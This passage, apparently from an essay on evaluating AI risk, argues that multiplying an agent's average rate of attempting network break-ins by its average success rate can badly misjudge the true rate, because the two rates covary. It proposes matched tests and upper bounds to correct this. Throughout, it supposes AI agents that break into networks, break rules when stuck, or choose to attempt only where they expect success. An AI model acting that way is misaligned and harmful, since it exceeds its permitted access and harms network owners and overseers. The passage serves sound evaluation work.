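The product of the averages is 0.25 in both cases. But if the agent tries most often where it is most likely to succeed, the true rate is 0.41. If it tries most often where it is likely to fail, the true rate is 0.09. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together:

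true rate = average attempt rate × average success rate + covariance

Here the covariance is 0.16 in the matched case and −0.16 in the reversed one.

This can change which model looks more dangerous. A second agent with attempt and success rates of 0.6 on both networks would break in at a rate of 0.36, so it looks more dangerous than the first agent, whose product is 0.25. But if the first agent's rates are matched, it breaks in at a rate of 0.41 and is the more dangerous of the two. Brown and Cox likewise objected that the terrorism formula omits correlations that can reverse its rankings.

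When capability is multiplied by propensity, the covariance that matters is between the two across situations for one model. Reasoning seems to raise both motive and capability, but that is a correlation across models and would not by itself make the product wrong for any one of them.

In some cases we can guess whether the product will be too low or too high. A model that weighs its chances, like Brown and Cox's patient attacker, will try mostly where it expects to succeed, so the product will be too low. An agent that breaks rules only when it is stuck may try mostly on well-protected networks, where it also tends to fail, and the product will then be too high. More capable models may be better at judging their chances, so a formula that worked for earlier models could underestimate the risk from later ones.

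The remedy is to multiply the rates within each situation and then average the products, weighting each situation by how often it occurs in real use. Huang and colleagues partly do this by multiplying, for each scenario, the scores for the three aspects it involves, but those scores come from separate sets of tasks. To capture the covariance, evaluators would have to measure attempts and successes in the same situations, using matched tests of capability and propensity.

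Without matched tests, a company can still calculate limits on the true rate. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two averages, because an agent cannot break in more often than it tries, or more often than it would succeed if it tried. If both averages are 0.5, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If an agent attempts break-ins on 1% of jobs and would succeed on 80%, the product is 0.8% and the upper limit is 1%, so the product can underestimate the true rate only slightly. But if it attempts break-ins on 1% of jobs and would succeed on only 2%, the product is 0.02% and the upper limit is still 1%, which is 50 times higher. An agent would reach that limit if it tried only on jobs where it was certain to succeed. Multiplying averages can therefore underestimate the risk most badly when both rates are low and a company is most likely to feel safe.
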